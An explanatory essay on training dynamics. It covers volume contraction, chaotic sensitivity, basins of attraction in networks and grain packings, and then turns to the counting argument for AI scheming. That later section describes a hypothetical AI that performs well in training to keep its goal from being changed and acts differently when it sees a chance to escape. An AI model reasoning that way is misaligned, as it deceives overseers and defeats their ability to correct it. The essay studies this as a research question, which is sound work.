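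A Jacobian describes the effect of only very small changes, so the researchers also tested larger ones. They moved the initial weights along a chosen direction by distances from 0.001 to 1,000, retrained the network, and compared the result with the Jacobian's prediction. For a typical unchanged direction, the prediction held over the whole range, with little effect on other directions. For the most strongly expanding direction, it broke down at distances between 0.1 and 1.

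They then shifted the trained weights along each direction to see how the network's predictions changed. On ordinary test images, shifts along the unchanged directions had almost no effect, while shifts along the expanding and contracting ones had a noticeable one. On images of random noise, all three kinds of direction had about the same effect, and on images with inverted colours the differences were also much smaller than on ordinary images.

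For example, suppose a weight is attached to a pixel that is blank in every training image. The pixel's value is always zero, so the loss doesn't depend on the weight, and training leaves it at its random initial value. Inverting the colours makes the pixel bright, and that random value then affects the output.

Several controls suggest that the unchanged directions come mainly from the structure of the images. When Belrose and Scherlis trained the network on random noise instead of digits, very few singular values were close to one. Shuffling the labels or starting from different random weights made much less difference, and the sets of unchanged directions still overlapped far more than would be expected by chance. A network that could move only along the unchanged directions could hardly learn unless it had about 4,000 of them, while about 300 contracting directions were enough for effective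 training.

The main measurement was repeated on LeNet-5, an image network with 61,706 weights, after it had been trained for three passes through a larger set of digit images. Its Jacobian has 3.8 billion entries, and computing the singular values took hundreds of processor-days. Most of the singular values were again very close to one. Computing the corresponding directions would have taken even longer, so their effect on this network's predictions was not tested.

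Most directions in these networks neither contracted nor expanded, whereas in a bowl-shaped loss every direction contracts. Along these directions, the final weights have nearly the same distribution as at initialization, so the network's behaviour on unusual inputs can depend on random initial values that training barely changed.

Belrose and Scherlis do not report the determinant, and the counts alone don't show whether total volume grew or shrank. Suppose the 500 expanding directions grew tenfold on average. If the 750 contracting ones shrank to a tenth, volume would fall by a factor of 10²⁵⁰. If they shrank only to a quarter, volume would rise by a factor of about 3 × 10⁴⁸. Even the nearly unchanged directions could matter, since 3,000 singular values of 0.999 multiply to about 0.05.

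The training used momentum, but the Jacobian covers only the weights, not the velocities. The heavy-ball method's constant contraction of phase-space volume therefore doesn't determine the missing number either.

### How small changes at the start affect a run

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, studied sensitivity in larger networks. They trained an image network, copied it, slightly changed the copy's weights, and trained both on the same batches in the same order. They then measured the *barrier* between the two trained networks, which is how far the loss rises along the straight line between their weights.

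In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, changing the weights by 0.01% of their initial scale at the start of training led to a large barrier between the trained networks with and without the change. Changing a single weight was enough. The same changes had much less effect after only 0.5% of training, and halfway through, only changes of about 10% of the initial scale produced any barrier. Reordering the neurons to match the two networks as closely as possible didn't reduce the barriers, which suggests that the networks had learned different functions.

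In the small digit network, a change in a random direction would have about a third of its length in the 500 expanding directions. A small disturbance can therefore grow even though the large majority of directions are unchanged.

Unlike in a simple model of chaos, the distance between two of these runs didn't grow exponentially over training. Jiménez-González and colleagues did find exponential growth with unusually large steps. They trained a network with 64 hidden neurons on handwritten digits, using the whole dataset at every step. With a step size of 10, differences that started at about 10⁻⁸ per weight roughly doubled with each step for the first 30 steps or so. With small steps, the differences didn't grow exponentially. Training reached 90% accuracy fastest at a step size of about 7.5, where nearly all starting points had begun to show exponential growth.

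### Chaos and contraction at the same time

*Lyapunov exponents* connect this kind of sensitivity to volume. Each exponent is the long-run average per step of the log of the factor by which small differences grow or shrink in some direction. A system has as many exponents as dimensions, and their sum is the average log of the volume factor. If any exponent is positive, nearby runs separate exponentially, but volume still shrinks if the sum is negative.

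*Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility* (Ly and Gong, 2025) calculates all the exponents for a network with two hidden neurons and four weights, trained on eight data points with a step size of 2.7. If the two neurons start with identical weights, they receive identical updates, so the settings with identical neurons form a plane that no run can leave. This plane contains a chaotic attractor that also draws in many runs that start outside the plane.

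The exponents are 0.119 and −0.104 within the plane, and −0.019 and −0.181 away from it. The four exponents sum to −0.185, so volume shrinks by about 17% per step even though nearby runs separate by about 13% per step. The two exponents within the plane sum to 0.015, so area there grows slightly at each step. The attractor can stay bounded despite this growth only because the steps fold the plane over itself.

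The plane attracts nearby runs only on average. Some points on the attractor repel nearby runs, which may then reach another plane, where the neurons have opposite weights, or diverge to infinity. Ly and Gong argue that this makes the basins of attraction *riddled*, meaning that every neighbourhood of a starting point that leads to one outcome, however small, contains a positive volume of starting points that lead to a different outcome.

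To test this, they measure the probability that two starting points a small distance ε apart lead to different outcomes. For small ε, this probability is proportional to a power of ε. The exponent is about 0.08 in the four-weight network, so halving the probability requires starting points about 6,000 times closer together.

Their main large example is VGG-12, an image network that they trained on handwritten digits with half of the labels randomized. Some neurons in its last hidden layer vanish during training, and Ly and Gong define the outcome as the set of neurons that vanish. A grid of about 65,000 starting points on one small plane led to 1,772 different outcomes. Around one point on this plane, the power was 0.000 ± 0.002 over ten orders of magnitude of ε. Changing the last stored bit of the weights led to a different outcome about 48% of the time. Pairs of networks from nearby starts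 disagreed on about 2.9% of predictions, however close the starts were.

In all, they trained about 500,000 networks, including the language model BERT, and found similar behaviour with many architectures and optimizers. With smaller steps, outcomes became reproducible but training performance got worse.

The evidence for riddled basins is much stronger in the four-weight network than in the large ones. Ly and Gong checked the theoretical conditions for riddling only in the small network, and describe the other results as consistent with riddling. An ordinary fractal boundary can also give a power close to zero if runs move chaotically for long enough before settling. In addition, no computer can test distances smaller than its rounding error.

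Riddling would make single runs unpredictable, but each outcome would still have a definite probability, because a riddled basin has a volume and any starting distribution with a density assigns it a probability. If the basins were mixed in the same proportions everywhere, any smooth starting distribution would give nearly the same probabilities, as with the roulette wheel. But the map for VGG-12 also shows broad regions where one outcome is more common than elsewhere, so the initialization distribution matters. Researchers cannot map such basins across the full weight space of a large network, although physicists have estimated basin volumes for packings of grains.

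### Evidence from large language models

The Jacobian of a model with a billion weights would have 10¹⁸ entries, so the evidence for language models comes mostly from comparing pairs of runs. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) describes experiments that slightly change a model during pre-training and then continue training both versions. At a sensitive moment, a relative change of about 10⁻⁵ in the weights hardly affected the validation loss. But after 200 more steps, the two versions disagreed about the most likely next token in 35.7% of cases and gave different answers to 16.2% of benchmark questions.

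This sensitivity was concentrated in certain periods of training, and the pattern also appeared in a model with a billion weights. The optimizer's stored averages of past gradients mattered as much as the weights, so a Jacobian of the weights alone would miss part of the effect. Stabilizing training at the sensitive moments reduced the disagreement to 0.83% but raised the validation loss by 0.11 nats (units of log probability).

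Sensitivity doesn't always fade as training continues. Kwok and colleagues also fine-tuned versions of BERT saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of initial training. On two of the five language tasks, small changes led to the largest barriers in the version with the most training. In some cases, longer initial training also made OLMo, a language model with over a billion weights, less stable when they fine-tuned it on mathematics problems.

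*MoE Pretraining* (2026) studies language models that send each token to a few of many "expert" subnetworks. Splitting the same computation across machines differently changes the rounding errors, which sends some tokens to different experts and leads to a different model of about the same quality.

Even in the largest of these models, two runs can separate along a few expanding directions while total volume shrinks, so none of these comparisons can establish whether volume grew or shrank. Two runs with similar losses or benchmark scores may also have reached different functions.

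## Packings of grains: equal probability tested under energy minimization

Physicists have measured basins of attraction in a box of grains, a dissipative system simpler than a neural network. Sand poured into a jar soon settles into a *packing*, an arrangement in which the grains hold each other in place. Which packing forms depends on where the grains started and how they lost energy. In 1989 the physicist Sam Edwards and his student Robert Oakeshott proposed ignoring these details and treating all stable packings of the same grains in the same volume as equally likely.

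### An assumption without Gibbs's justification

Edwards and Oakeshott modelled their theory on the statistical mechanics of gases. Volume replaces energy, the log of the number of packings replaces entropy, and *compactivity*, which is higher for looser packings, replaces temperature. Edwards assumed the equal probabilities rather than deriving them. *Edwards Statistical Mechanics for Jammed Granular Matter* (Baule, Morone and colleagues, 2017) quotes him: "We assume this; it is the analog of the ergodic hypothesis."

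J. Willard Gibbs had made the same assumption about the states of a gas with a given energy. But a gas keeps moving from state to state, and its motion preserves phase-space volume. Grains are too heavy for heat to move, so a packing stays in its energy minimum until something disturbs it. Baule and colleagues add that Liouville's theorem doesn't hold for grains, because they lose energy to friction. Once the grains are at rest, every probability distribution over packings is invariant, as with the two wells.

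Experiments in the 1990s gave the proposal some support. Researchers repeatedly tapped containers of glass beads and found that, once the taps had erased the effects of the initial pouring, the density depended only on how hard they tapped. This suggested that a theory with few variables might work, but it didn't show that the individual packings were equally likely.

If we ignore the few loose grains that can rattle around, each packing in a fixed box is a separate point in the space of positions. One can therefore count packings, unlike goals that vary continuously. But one still has to decide which packings to count, because they differ in stability. In some, no single grain can move to make the packing denser, but two grains moving together can. Baule and colleagues argue that equal probability is plausible only among packings with the same degree of stability.

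Early tests contradicted Edwards's hypothesis that all stable packings are equally probable. Physics Today's *A thermodynamic theory of granular material endures* (2017) describes a 2009 study that listed every packing of seven disks and found that some appeared more often than others in experiments. Listing every packing is impractical for larger systems, since even 100 grains have more stable packings than there are atoms in the universe. The alternative is to measure the packings' basins of attraction, much as one could check a die by measuring its faces instead of rolling it.

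### Finding packings from random starts

In *Numerical test of the Edwards conjecture* (2016), Martiniani, Schrenk and colleagues simulated 64 frictionless disks of slightly different sizes in a square box. Each disk had a hard core and a soft shell, and disks repelled each other when their shells overlapped.

To produce a packing, the researchers first drew a random arrangement of the hard cores, with every non-overlapping arrangement equally likely. A fluid of hard disks has this distribution at equilibrium, so the Liouville measure can justify the starting distribution. They then added the shells all at once, which created many overlaps, and moved the disks to lower the energy until it reached a minimum.

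As with training from random weights, the probability of each minimum is the starting probability of its basin. Because the starts are uniform, this is the basin's share of the total volume:

pᵢ = vᵢ/V

Here vᵢ is the volume of the basin of packing i, and V is the volume of all the starting arrangements that lead to stable packings. Edwards's assumption holds for this procedure only if all the basins have the same volume.

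### Estimating the volume of a basin

The positions of 64 disks have 128 coordinates, and volumes in so many dimensions are hard to estimate. *When you can't count, sample! Computable entropies beyond equilibrium from basin volumes* (Casiulis and Martiniani, 2024) shows that choosing random points in a large ball around the minimum and counting how many lie in the basin fails even when the basin is a cube. Most of a high-dimensional cube's volume is in its corners, which fill a tiny fraction of the space around them. With 100 million random points, the estimated volume of a 30-dimensional cube is essentially zero.

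Their method uses random walks that stay inside the basin. Imaginary springs of different stiffness k tie the walks to the minimum r₀, so each walk explores an effective volume:

vₖ = ∫ exp(−k|r − r₀|²/2) dr, over all points r in the basin

The calculation works as follows:

1. Choose a spring so stiff that the walk almost never reaches the edge of the basin. The effective volume is then the integral of a bell curve, which has a known formula.
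2. Run further walks with weaker and weaker springs. After each proposed step, minimize the energy from the new point, and reject the step if this leads to a different packing.
3. Compare walks with similar springs. The average of exp((k − j)|r − r₀|²/2) over a walk with stiffness k equals vⱼ/vₖ, the ratio of the effective volumes for stiffnesses j and k.
4. Multiply these ratios together until the stiffness reaches zero, where the effective volume is the basin's actual volume.

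The walks also exchange positions occasionally, so those with weak springs don't get stuck in one corner. In practice, a more elaborate formula combines the data from all the walks at once. For a cube in 500 dimensions, the error stayed below 10%. A basin takes much more work than a cube because every step requires a new minimization. According to Physics Today, one 64-disk packing took about a week.

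### Two ways of counting packings

Suppose an energy landscape has four packings, with basin volumes of 6, 3, 2 and 1. Random starts find them with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/6 and 1/12. The *Boltzmann entropy* counts them equally and is the log of their number, ln 4 ≈ 1.39. The *Gibbs entropy* weights them by probability:

−(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p₄ ln p₄) ≈ 1.20

This is the entropy of about 3.3 equally likely packings. If all four basins had a volume of 3, both entropies would be 1.39. The Gibbs entropy is lower than the Boltzmann entropy unless all the packings are equally likely, so the gap between them measures how unequal the probabilities are.

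The Gibbs entropy is fairly easy to estimate because it is the average of −ln p over the packings that random starts find. The Boltzmann entropy requires the total number of packings, which equals the total volume divided by the average basin volume. But random starts find large basins more often than small ones, so averaging the volume over starts gives too high a value. In the example, it gives about 4.2 instead of 3, and therefore a count of 2.9 packings instead of 4. Averaging 1/v over the starts corrects the bias because it gives 1/3, the reciprocal of the true average volume.

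A real landscape has very many small basins, which random starts rarely find but which dominate the average of 1/v. Martiniani and colleagues therefore fitted a curve to the observed log volumes and used it to estimate how many small basins they had missed. Two kinds of curve gave consistent results, but the Boltzmann entropy still depends on this extrapolation.

### Equality at the unjamming point

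Martiniani and colleagues measured basins at eight packing fractions between 0.828 and 0.86, with several hundred packings at each. The *packing fraction* is the total area of the disks, including their shells, divided by the area of the box. At the higher packing fractions, the Gibbs entropy was clearly below the Boltzmann entropy, so the packings were not equally likely. The gap narrowed as the packing fraction fell, and extrapolation suggested that it would close near 0.82.

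This result surprised the researchers. An earlier study of 16 disks at a single density had found that basin volumes differed by up to several orders of magnitude. Martiniani told Physics Today that before the test, "we already felt it was wrong, full stop."

A second analysis found that packings with higher pressure had smaller basins. The probability of a packing of N disks was roughly proportional to its pressure raised to the power −Nλ. If λ were 0.1, a packing of 64 disks with twice the pressure of another would be about 84 times less likely. The measured λ fell as density decreased, and a straight-line extrapolation reached zero at a density of 0.82 ± 0.07. This margin is wider than the whole range of densities in the study, and λ stopped falling at the lowest densities, which Martiniani and colleagues attribute to the small number of disks.

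To support this explanation, they studied how pressure varies between packings in systems of up to 128 disks, without measuring the basins. Near one density, the relative differences in pressure grew with system size, while earlier work suggested that the differences in log volume would not grow in the same way. If so, λ must approach zero at that density, which they estimated as 0.841 ± 0.003 by extrapolating to an infinite system.

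This matches their estimate of the *unjamming point*, the density below which the disks no longer lock together. Real grains are so hard to compress that their packings are usually very close to this point, so equal probability there would cover the case Edwards cared about. But for large systems, the evidence comes from pressures and a theoretical argument rather than measured basins.

Equal entropies per disk do not imply equal probabilities. Casiulis and Martiniani derive a formula in which the gap per disk between the two entropies vanishes as λ goes to zero. A gap of 0.001 per disk would be very hard to detect, but with a million disks it would add up to 1,000, and the effective number of packings would be about 10⁴³⁴ times smaller than the actual number.

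At densities above unjamming, packings with the same pressure had similar basin volumes. Equal weighting might therefore work over a wider range if it applied only to packings that share both density and pressure.

### X-ray experiments on tapped beads

In *Experimental Test on Edwards Volume Ensemble of Tapped Granular Packings*, Yuan, Xing and colleagues (2021) tested Edwards's theory on real beads with friction. They tapped containers of three types of plastic beads, 5 or 6 mm across, until the density settled, which took about 10 to 4,000 taps. They then located the beads with a medical CT scanner and measured the volume around small groups of them.

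Edwards's theory predicts this probability for a volume V:

P(V) = Ω(V) e^(−V/χ)/Z

Here Ω(V) is the number of packings with that volume, χ is the compactivity, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Nobody knows Ω(V) in advance, but it cancels when one divides the distributions for two tapping strengths. The log of the ratio should then be linear in V, and Yuan and colleagues found that it was for all three types of bead. They also calculated compactivity from the volume fluctuations and got consistent values.

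Tapping with the same strength produced similar compactivities in all three types of bead, but only when the loosest packing of each type was assigned infinite compactivity. With one reference density for all the beads, the compactivities were no longer similar.

These results support the form of the distribution but don't show that packings of equal volume are equally likely. If some were a thousand times as likely as others, in proportions that didn't depend on the strength of tapping, Ω(V) would be a sum of unequal weights instead of a number of packings. It would still cancel, and the graph would still be a straight line.

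Yuan and Wang (2025), in *Critical evaluations of different implementations of Edwards volume ensemble*, point out that the two measures of compactivity should agree because both come from the same formula. They also compare tapped packings with packings sheared by sliding the layers of beads back and forth. In tapped packings, entropy rose linearly with the average number of contacts per bead, along the same line for all the bead types. Sheared packings did not follow that line. They suggest that tapping explores the landscape more evenly because it lifts the beads out of their current minimum.

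Some packing procedures clearly violate equal probability. Baule and colleagues describe a computer algorithm whose typical packings would be extremely rare if all packings were equally likely. They also report that in simulations where gentle tapping left some contacts unbroken, repeated runs of the same procedure settled into different distributions.

### How the minimizer changes the basins

Physicists usually define a basin by steepest descent, which is gradient flow on the energy. Computing this flow accurately is slow, so Martiniani and colleagues used FIRE, a minimizer that adds momentum. As in the two-well example, momentum can carry the disks over a ridge into another packing's basin.

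Suryadevara, Casiulis and Martiniani (2026), in *The Basins of Attraction of Soft Sphere Packings Are Not Fractal*, measured how often this happens. Martiniani also led the earlier test. The team followed steepest descent with CVODE, a program for solving differential equations, and tightened its error limits until the end points stopped changing. They then ran other methods from the same random starts and checked whether each reached the same packing.

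With about 64 disks or more, FIRE almost never assigned a starting point to the right basin. Neither did L-BFGS, another popular minimizer, which estimates the curvature to choose its steps. In a picture of 640,000 starting points for 128 disks, neither method got a single point right. Plain gradient descent also failed in nearly all cases beyond 128 disks when it used a step-size rule from earlier work. With small enough steps it was accurate, but very slow.

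The basins had smooth boundaries under CVODE but appeared as small, scattered pieces under FIRE and L-BFGS. Suryadevara and colleagues therefore warn against using fractal basins to explain why neural network training is sensitive to its starting point. But their results concern gradient flow, whereas Ly and Gong trained networks with large steps. Such steps can fold the weight space, so the basins of those training runs needn't resemble the basins of gradient flow.

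The minimizers FIRE and L-BFGS reached the same set of packings as steepest descent, but with different probabilities. At a packing fraction of 0.9, Suryadevara and colleagues estimated the volumes of five basins for each system size. Both minimizers made these basins too large, and the error grew with the number of disks. Random starts tend to select large basins, and the total volume is fixed, so other basins must have become smaller. The researchers call this a "rich gets richer" effect.

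### What this means for the 2016 test

The earlier test used FIRE both to find the packings and to check whether each step of a random walk stayed in the basin. It therefore measured FIRE's own basins, for which pᵢ = vᵢ/V is still correct. Equal volumes would mean that FIRE finds the packings with equal probability from uniform starts. However, a basin might consist of separate pieces. A walk that takes small steps and never leaves the basin could miss some of them, and the volume estimate would then be too low.

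The test doesn't establish that steepest descent finds packings with equal probability. If FIRE exaggerates the differences between basins near unjamming, as it seems to at 0.9, the true basins could be more equal than the measured ones. But Suryadevara and colleagues didn't repeat the entropy comparison near unjamming. They found that FIRE shifts the apparent unjamming point in small systems, although the estimates for infinite systems remain close to 0.842.

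The energy landscape alone doesn't determine the probabilities of its minima, although Casiulis and Martiniani describe the 2016 result as a property of the landscape that doesn't depend on how one prepares the packings. Steepest descent and FIRE, run from the same starting distribution, produce the same packings with different probabilities. Even if all the basins had equal volume, starts concentrated in one part of the space would make some packings more likely than others. Real grains reach their packings by a different process, which involves friction, gravity and collisions.

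Casiulis and Martiniani also list remaining tests, including tests on three-dimensional packings and on packings at constant pressure, and suggest applying the method to neural networks. Equal weighting can hold in a dissipative system, as it appears to for FIRE near unjamming. But the same disks, starting distribution and minimizer gave unequal probabilities at a packing fraction of 0.86, so counting the minima was not enough to determine their probabilities.

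## The counting argument for scheming

The argument that training will probably produce a schemer relies on counting goals rather than packings of grains. Nobody has listed the possible goals or measured how often training leads to each.

The argument concerns AIs that understand their own training and can plan ahead. Suppose such an AI wants to prove as many theorems as possible over the next century. If it performs badly in training, its programmers may change its goal, so it has a reason to perform well now and pursue theorems later. An AI that wants to collect rare stamps would have the same reason. Carlsmith's strict version of the argument, which *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* quotes, has four steps:

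1. A model that isn't a schemer needs fairly specific goals to get high reward in training.
2. A schemer can get high reward with a very wide range of long-term goals.
3. There are therefore "more" schemers than non-schemers among the models that get high reward.
4. Other things equal, we should expect training to select a schemer.

Carlsmith doesn't endorse the last step, because training might favour non-schemers even if there are fewer of them. The "hazy" version, which Carlsmith finds more convincing, doesn't need that step. There seem to be "lots of ways" for a model to become a schemer and still get high reward, so the possibility deserves "substantive weight" unless we have reason to think that training avoids it. Carlsmith admits that this version is "not especially principled", and it doesn't yield a number.

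### The overfitting parallel

Belrose and Pope reply with an argument of the same form that has a false conclusion. A network must compute a fairly specific function to do well on new data, but a network that only memorizes its training data can do almost anything on other inputs. So there are more functions that memorize than generalize, and by this argument training should produce networks that memorize.

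Their example is a network that Caballero and colleagues (2022) trained to add two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, and a function could assign any sum to any pair. The training data contained only 992 problems. About 10⁴³⁰'⁰⁹⁶'⁵⁶¹ functions answer all of them correctly.

For each remaining problem, only one answer in 19,999 is right. Belrose and Pope say that the fraction of these functions with more than 50% accuracy on new problems is too small for standard software to compute. Calculated with logarithms, it is about 1 in 10 to the power of 185 million. If training chose uniformly among the functions that fit the data, the network would almost certainly fail on new problems, but such networks do generalize.

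Belrose and Pope cite experiments by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showing that networks can represent the bad functions. The researchers "poisoned" image networks by rewarding them for errors on a second set of images. The poisoned networks had nearly perfect accuracy on the training data but less than 53% on test images, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5% on test images, even though many bad solutions lay close to the weights it found.

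Belrose and Pope say both arguments go wrong by relying on the principle of indifference. They point out that the principle holds for dice only because people design them that way, and that dividing the outcomes into "it happens" and "it doesn't" would give any event a probability of 50%.

The philosopher Michael Huemer would restrict the principle of indifference to variables that explain the others. If an AI's goals explain its behaviour, one could then apply the principle to goals but not to behaviour, which would save the scheming argument but not the overfitting one. Belrose and Pope answer that goals only summarize patterns of behaviour. Carlsmith objects that people do book flights to New York because they want to go there. Belrose later explained that his and Pope's point about goals matters only to readers who still accept some form of indifference.

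The addition example shows that one can't predict what training will produce by counting the functions that fit the data. It doesn't support the essay's conclusion that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. After an argument for scheming is refuted, the probability still has to be estimated from the other evidence.

Belrose and Pope offer some other evidence. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply when it sees a chance to escape. But networks can learn sharp changes when a task requires them. A chess network may choose a completely different move because one pawn is on a different square.

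### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith replied with an analogy. Suppose we know only that Bob ate at a restaurant in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. It seems reasonable to think he probably ate Chinese food. We then learn that the week before, Bob chose among 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room, and played golf. Counting would have suggested the cinema, but Carlsmith doubts that this failure should change our view about the restaurant much.

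The analogy understates the evidence from overfitting. Networks have generalized on many tasks, so a better comparison would be someone who has passed over the most common option every week for years. The number of Chinese restaurants would then be weak evidence about that person's next meal.

Carlsmith accepts that evidence about what training favours could outweigh a count, but says we need to know whether schemers are the type of model it favours. A schemer doesn't overfit in the usual sense, because it pursues the same goal during training and afterwards. A common explanation for why networks generalize is that training favours simple functions. This might make schemers more likely, since they can have very simple goals, or less likely, since they must do extra reasoning to hide those goals. Carlsmith thinks the extra reasoning matters more.

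Carlsmith also asks what should replace the principle of indifference. If one of 1,000 people in a town is a murderer and we know nothing else, it seems natural to give each person a probability of about 1/1,000. But nothing divides the space of goals into equal units the way a town is divided into people.

### Counting programs and weights

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, agrees that counting functions is a mistake and would instead count the programs or weight settings that compute them. Suppose some data points lie on a straight line. Only one function continues the line, while countless others fit the points but behave arbitrarily elsewhere. But a huge number of programs compute the straight line, because a short program leaves room for extra code that does nothing.

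If programs are 100 bits long and a function needs only 20 particular bits, the other 80 can take any values, so 2⁸⁰ programs compute it. A function that needs 50 particular bits has only 2⁵⁰ programs. A thousand such functions would have about a millionth as many programs as the simple one, but 2⁴⁰ of them would have about a thousand times as many. Counting programs therefore favours a simple function over any single complex one, but a large enough group of complex functions can still outweigh it.

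In the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, defenders of this approach derived the preference for short programs from indifference over bits. If each bit a computer reads is equally likely to be 0 or 1, each extra bit a function requires halves its probability. Critics objected that this relies on substantive assumptions about which programs are likely, and that results about idealized computers needn't apply to neural networks.

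Another commenter argued that counting and simplicity lead to the same conclusion about goals. "The goal is" followed by a random word takes fewer instructions than "the goal is helpfulness", and most random words would give the AI a goal that its designers didn't want. A sceptic replied that counting adds nothing once we weight the possibilities by simplicity. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost all guesses about its bias are wrong, yet we can be confident that it is close to 0.6.

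The sceptic also cited an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues (2023) trained an AI to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. The AI learned to go right instead of to seek the coin. Moving the coin to a random place in a few per cent of the training levels corrected this, even though countless strange rules would also have fitted the new training data.

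The experiment may not carry over to schemers. The game-playing AI couldn't pretend to want the coin, so its mistakes in training revealed what it had learned. A capable schemer would collect the coin whatever its goal, so adding examples might not expose it. This reply assumes that the AI can already scheme and that training hasn't yet given it a different goal.

Participants in an online debate in May 2026 made similar arguments. One said that reducing an AI's mind to its goal might distort proportions as badly as a map projection that makes Greenland look almost as large as Africa. Another replied that friendly goals would make up a tiny share under almost any reasonable measure. In this participant's example, some of the possible floating-point settings of a gigantic transformer's weights would produce a superintelligence, but only a vanishing fraction of those would be friendly.

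The first participant answered with an example from biology. Most DNA sequences that could produce something as intelligent as a mouse would probably produce a blob of brain without legs, but evolution reliably produces legs. So a tiny share of the possibilities can have a high probability if the process selects for it. Both participants thought that counting possibilities provides some evidence, but that the main task is to understand how training selects among them.

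### An objection from physics

Belrose and Pope's essay doesn't mention Liouville's theorem, but the physics of a gas suggests a further objection to counting weight settings by volume:

1. One of the main reasons for counting a gas's states by volume is that its motion preserves volume.
2. Training by gradient descent doesn't preserve volume in parameter space.
3. This reason for counting by volume therefore doesn't apply to trained networks.

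*Evolution of Phase Space Probabilities* supports the first premise by calling Liouville's theorem the reason physicists can divide phase space into tiny cells and treat each one as a state. Entropy, which is often the log of a number of states, appears as a driving force in many equations of physics. In *Why does entropy drive evolution equations?*, Peletier (2026) argues that it plays this role because it characterizes the invariant measure of an underlying random process. If so, a count of states helps predict what a system will do because it reflects a measure that the dynamics preserve.

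Some philosophers reject the first premise and would justify the Liouville measure by observed frequencies instead. That wouldn't help someone who wants to count networks by volume, because they would then need to observe how often training produces each kind of network.

The second premise has exceptions. Energy-conserving optimizers preserve phase-space volume, but their designers can choose almost any distribution over the weights. Random noise can also give training a smooth invariant distribution. But that distribution depends on the loss and the noise, and training may be far too short to approach it.

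The closest published argument is in Scherlis and Belrose (2025), *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*. They consider the idea that training works like Bayesian inference, so that the final density at any setting of the weights depends only on its initial density and its loss. They show that this fails for a bowl-shaped loss whose curvature differs between directions, because gradient flow concentrates the weights much faster in steep directions.

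Suppose the starting weights in the bowl with curvatures 1 and 4 have the same spread in both directions. Bayesian inference would leave them at most twice as spread out in the flatter direction as in the steeper one, however strongly we weight the loss. Under gradient flow, the ratio of the two spreads reaches 20 after one unit of time and keeps growing.

### How far the objection reaches

The objection removes one justification for counting by volume, but it doesn't show that scheming is unlikely. The true probability could be higher or lower than the count suggests. The objection also doesn't apply directly to the strict argument, which counts goals and doesn't involve volume in parameter space.

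Even if the dynamics singled out a measure on the weights, this measure wouldn't be uniform over goals. Suppose a model has three weights that are each 0 or 1, and its output is their product. If all eight settings have equal probability, the output is 0 with probability 7/8 and 1 with probability 1/8. Similarly, the probability of a goal would be the total measure of the weight settings that produce it, so a uniform measure on the weights would usually give different goals different probabilities.

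A count remains meaningful if it weights each minimum by the initial probability of its basin, which is the probability that training starts there. Scherlis and Belrose reject the Bayesian picture within a basin, but similarly propose that the total probability of a low-loss region is proportional to the initial probability of the basin around it. This is exactly true for gradient flow, because each basin keeps its initial probability throughout training.

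For example, suppose a loss has 100 minima, and the network is a schemer at 99 of them. The basins of those 99 minima together hold 30% of the initial mass, and the basin of the remaining minimum holds 70%. Suppose also that the low-loss region around the remaining minimum is five times as large as the one around each of the 99.

| Way of counting | Share of schemers |
|---|---|
| Number of minima | 99% |
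| Volume of the low-loss regions | 95% |
| Initial mass of the basins | 30% |

Only the last row gives the probability that gradient flow produces a schemer. The other minimum is 231 times as probable as the average schemer minimum, so it is more probable than all 99 schemer minima combined. With a different initialization distribution, the basins of the 99 schemer minima might hold 99.9% of the probability mass, and counting minima would then slightly underestimate the probability of a schemer.

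### Does volume predict what training finds?

Volume could still be a useful guide if experiments showed that it predicts the results of training. In 2022, Chiang and colleagues proposed the *volume hypothesis*, which attributes generalization mainly to the architecture. They argued that among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that do well on new data take up much more volume than those that do badly. If so, almost any method of finding a good fit would tend to find a network that generalizes.

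Chiang and colleagues tested this with *Guess and Check*, which draws random weights until the network fits all the training data. Among the settings that fit, the chance of drawing each one depends only on the distribution the weights are drawn from. The resulting networks did about as well on new data as networks trained by SGD with similar loss, after adjusting for the scale of the weights.

*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) traced this result to poorly chosen initial weights for SGD. Chiang and colleagues had drawn each weight uniformly from −1 to 1, which made the network's outputs large. Once such a network classifies every training image correctly, its loss and gradients are tiny, so SGD almost stops.

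Peleg and Hein used each method to produce 2,000 small image networks that correctly classified 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original initial weights, the average accuracy on new images was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for Guess and Check. With better-scaled initial weights, the average rose to 96.3% for SGD but did not improve for Guess and Check.

This is strong evidence that volume alone doesn't determine the outcome. Multiplying all the weights in a layer by a positive number doesn't change how these networks classify images. Each possible classifier therefore had the same initial probability under all the different uniform initializations, yet SGD ended with very different accuracies.

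Making the networks wider also helped SGD but had little effect on Guess and Check. Making them deeper hurt both, which suggests that the effect of depth came from the architecture. But these experiments used only two classes and at most 32 training images, because guessing becomes too slow with more. A classifier that labels images at random has a 1 in 65,536 chance of fitting 16 images and about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of fitting 32.

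Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved results about width and depth in a simpler setting, where a product of weight matrices must reconstruct a matrix from a limited number of measurements. The true matrix has low rank, meaning that a few patterns generate all its entries. For linear networks and some nonlinear ones, as the layers get wider, Guess and Check becomes no better at predicting the unmeasured part than a single random draw that ignores the data. Earlier work had proved that gradient descent can generalize well on such problems.

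Depth has the opposite effect. For linear networks with suitably normalized random weights, Alexander and colleagues prove that Guess and Check approaches perfect reconstruction as the number of layers grows. This is probably because a product of many random matrices tends to be close to rank one, so random deep networks already tend to produce simple matrices. Whether volume favours generalization can therefore depend on the network's shape, even for a single kind of task.

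Some later results are more favourable to the volume hypothesis. Yang and colleagues (2026) used methods from molecular simulation to estimate how much volume corresponds to each combination of training loss and test performance. In many of their models, most of the low-loss volume belonged to networks that did at least as well as carefully trained ones. In one example, this advantage disappeared when the network was wide enough.

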